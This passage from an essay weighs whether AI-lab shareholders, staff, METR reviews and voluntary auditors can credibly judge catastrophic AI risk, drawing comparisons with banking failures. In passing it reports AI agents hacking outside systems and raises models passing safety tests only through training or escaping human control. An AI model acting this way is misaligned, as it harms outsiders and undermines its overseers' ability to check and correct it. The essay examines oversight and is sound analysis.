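chance of disaster < 1 ÷ (1 + 5k)

The cutoff is 17 percent when cash keeps all its value, 29 percent when it keeps half, and 67 percent when it keeps a tenth. So an employee's shares can reveal something about an AI-assisted cyberattack that ruins the company, less about one that wrecks the economy, and nothing about extinction. They can reveal the most about events like the scandal or a market crash in which AI itself remains safe.

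However, shares can fall long before a catastrophe, and cash is useful in the meantime. Someone who expects a frightening accident to make governments ban new models should sell, even if they think the ban will save everyone. Someone who expects the world to end in five years might sell to enjoy the money. Selling shares to buy an index fund would not be evidence of that second belief, but selling them and spending all the money would be a clue, as was Nate Soares's decision not to save for retirement.

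The test with second homes fails for the same reason, since someone who expects nobody to survive gains nothing financially by choosing a savings account over a beach house. If Anthropic's staff keep their shares when they become free to sell in 2027, that won't prove that they never believed their own warnings, as critics might argue, or that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe, as the company might argue.

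### The case for trusting shareholders and insiders

Shareholders have a great deal to lose from a safety failure, and at an AI lab they can lose it early. X-Risk Daily reported that on 18 August 2026, after its agent had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Subprime lending, by contrast, stayed profitable until house prices began to fall. Shareholders in an AI lab therefore have a better reason to prevent small disasters than shareholders in a mortgage lender had in 2005.

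The incentive covers only part of the danger. As in the example of the leveraged bank, shareholders can't lose more than their shares, however much damage the company does to others. A company can also protect its share price by explaining an accident away. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from the letter. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic may have honestly misread the incidents, but its explanation was also the one shareholders would have preferred.

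AI staff have more at stake than their shares, because a catastrophe would also kill them and their families, a risk no banker faced. This makes it less plausible that they are simply cynical, but even a fully liable owner takes a bad bet if they misjudge the odds. Some people may also accept a risk of death that others would refuse. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he feels the urgency of AI's benefits personally. Someone with that history might in good conscience accept a gamble that a healthy stranger in another country would not.

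Another reason to trust insiders is that they know the most, and outsiders who ignore what insiders know will make worse judgments. But companies do not always act on what their insiders know, as the case of UBS shows.

AI insiders also have less to know than the objection suggests. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because training taught it to pass the test. With measurement this poor, an expert's estimate depends heavily on judgment, the part a financial stake can distort most. It therefore makes sense for insiders to provide evidence and for someone else to judge it.

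### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has tried to act as that judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its conclusion that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers never intended. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

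In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

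The company and its reviewers reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The reasons matter more than the conclusion, because safety that comes from limited capability is lost as models improve. Subprime loans were similarly safe only while house prices kept rising.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described the review as "relatively lightweight" and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but readers would never see a review that the company had vetoed.

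Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

It used that power in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other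 developers.

There are decent reasons for such secrecy, but the public now has to take METR's word for much of the evidence, rather than Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR's staff are not waiting to sell Anthropic shares. However, investors in AAA securities also relied on the opinion of outsiders, the rating agencies.

### Who pays and appoints the checker

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the same date, each company is supposed to announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

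The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, they also call for companies to hire auditors a month before the companies need any standards for the auditors to check. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. A financial auditor can check a bank's accounts against accounting rules the bank did not write, but an AI auditor in January may have only the company's own first draft of its standards.

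Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, much as issuing banks paid the rating agencies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule removes one source of bias, but an evaluator can still want to keep a client as much as an employee wants the share price to rise.

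METR takes no cash from AI companies, which sets it apart from a rating agency. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) still concludes firmly that it is not. The companies give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money. METR says some of its roughly 35 employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though it is only a guess that the foundation meant the money for METR.

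METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not made it deferential. But so far it has agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody knows how METR or the lab would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep running.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges's best point is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Charging every lab a levy and letting a public body assign the evaluators would fix this, and would also meet Anthropic's objection to paying for them directly. It would not guarantee courage or good judgment, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had legal authority and still failed to act on the red flags at Bear Stearns.
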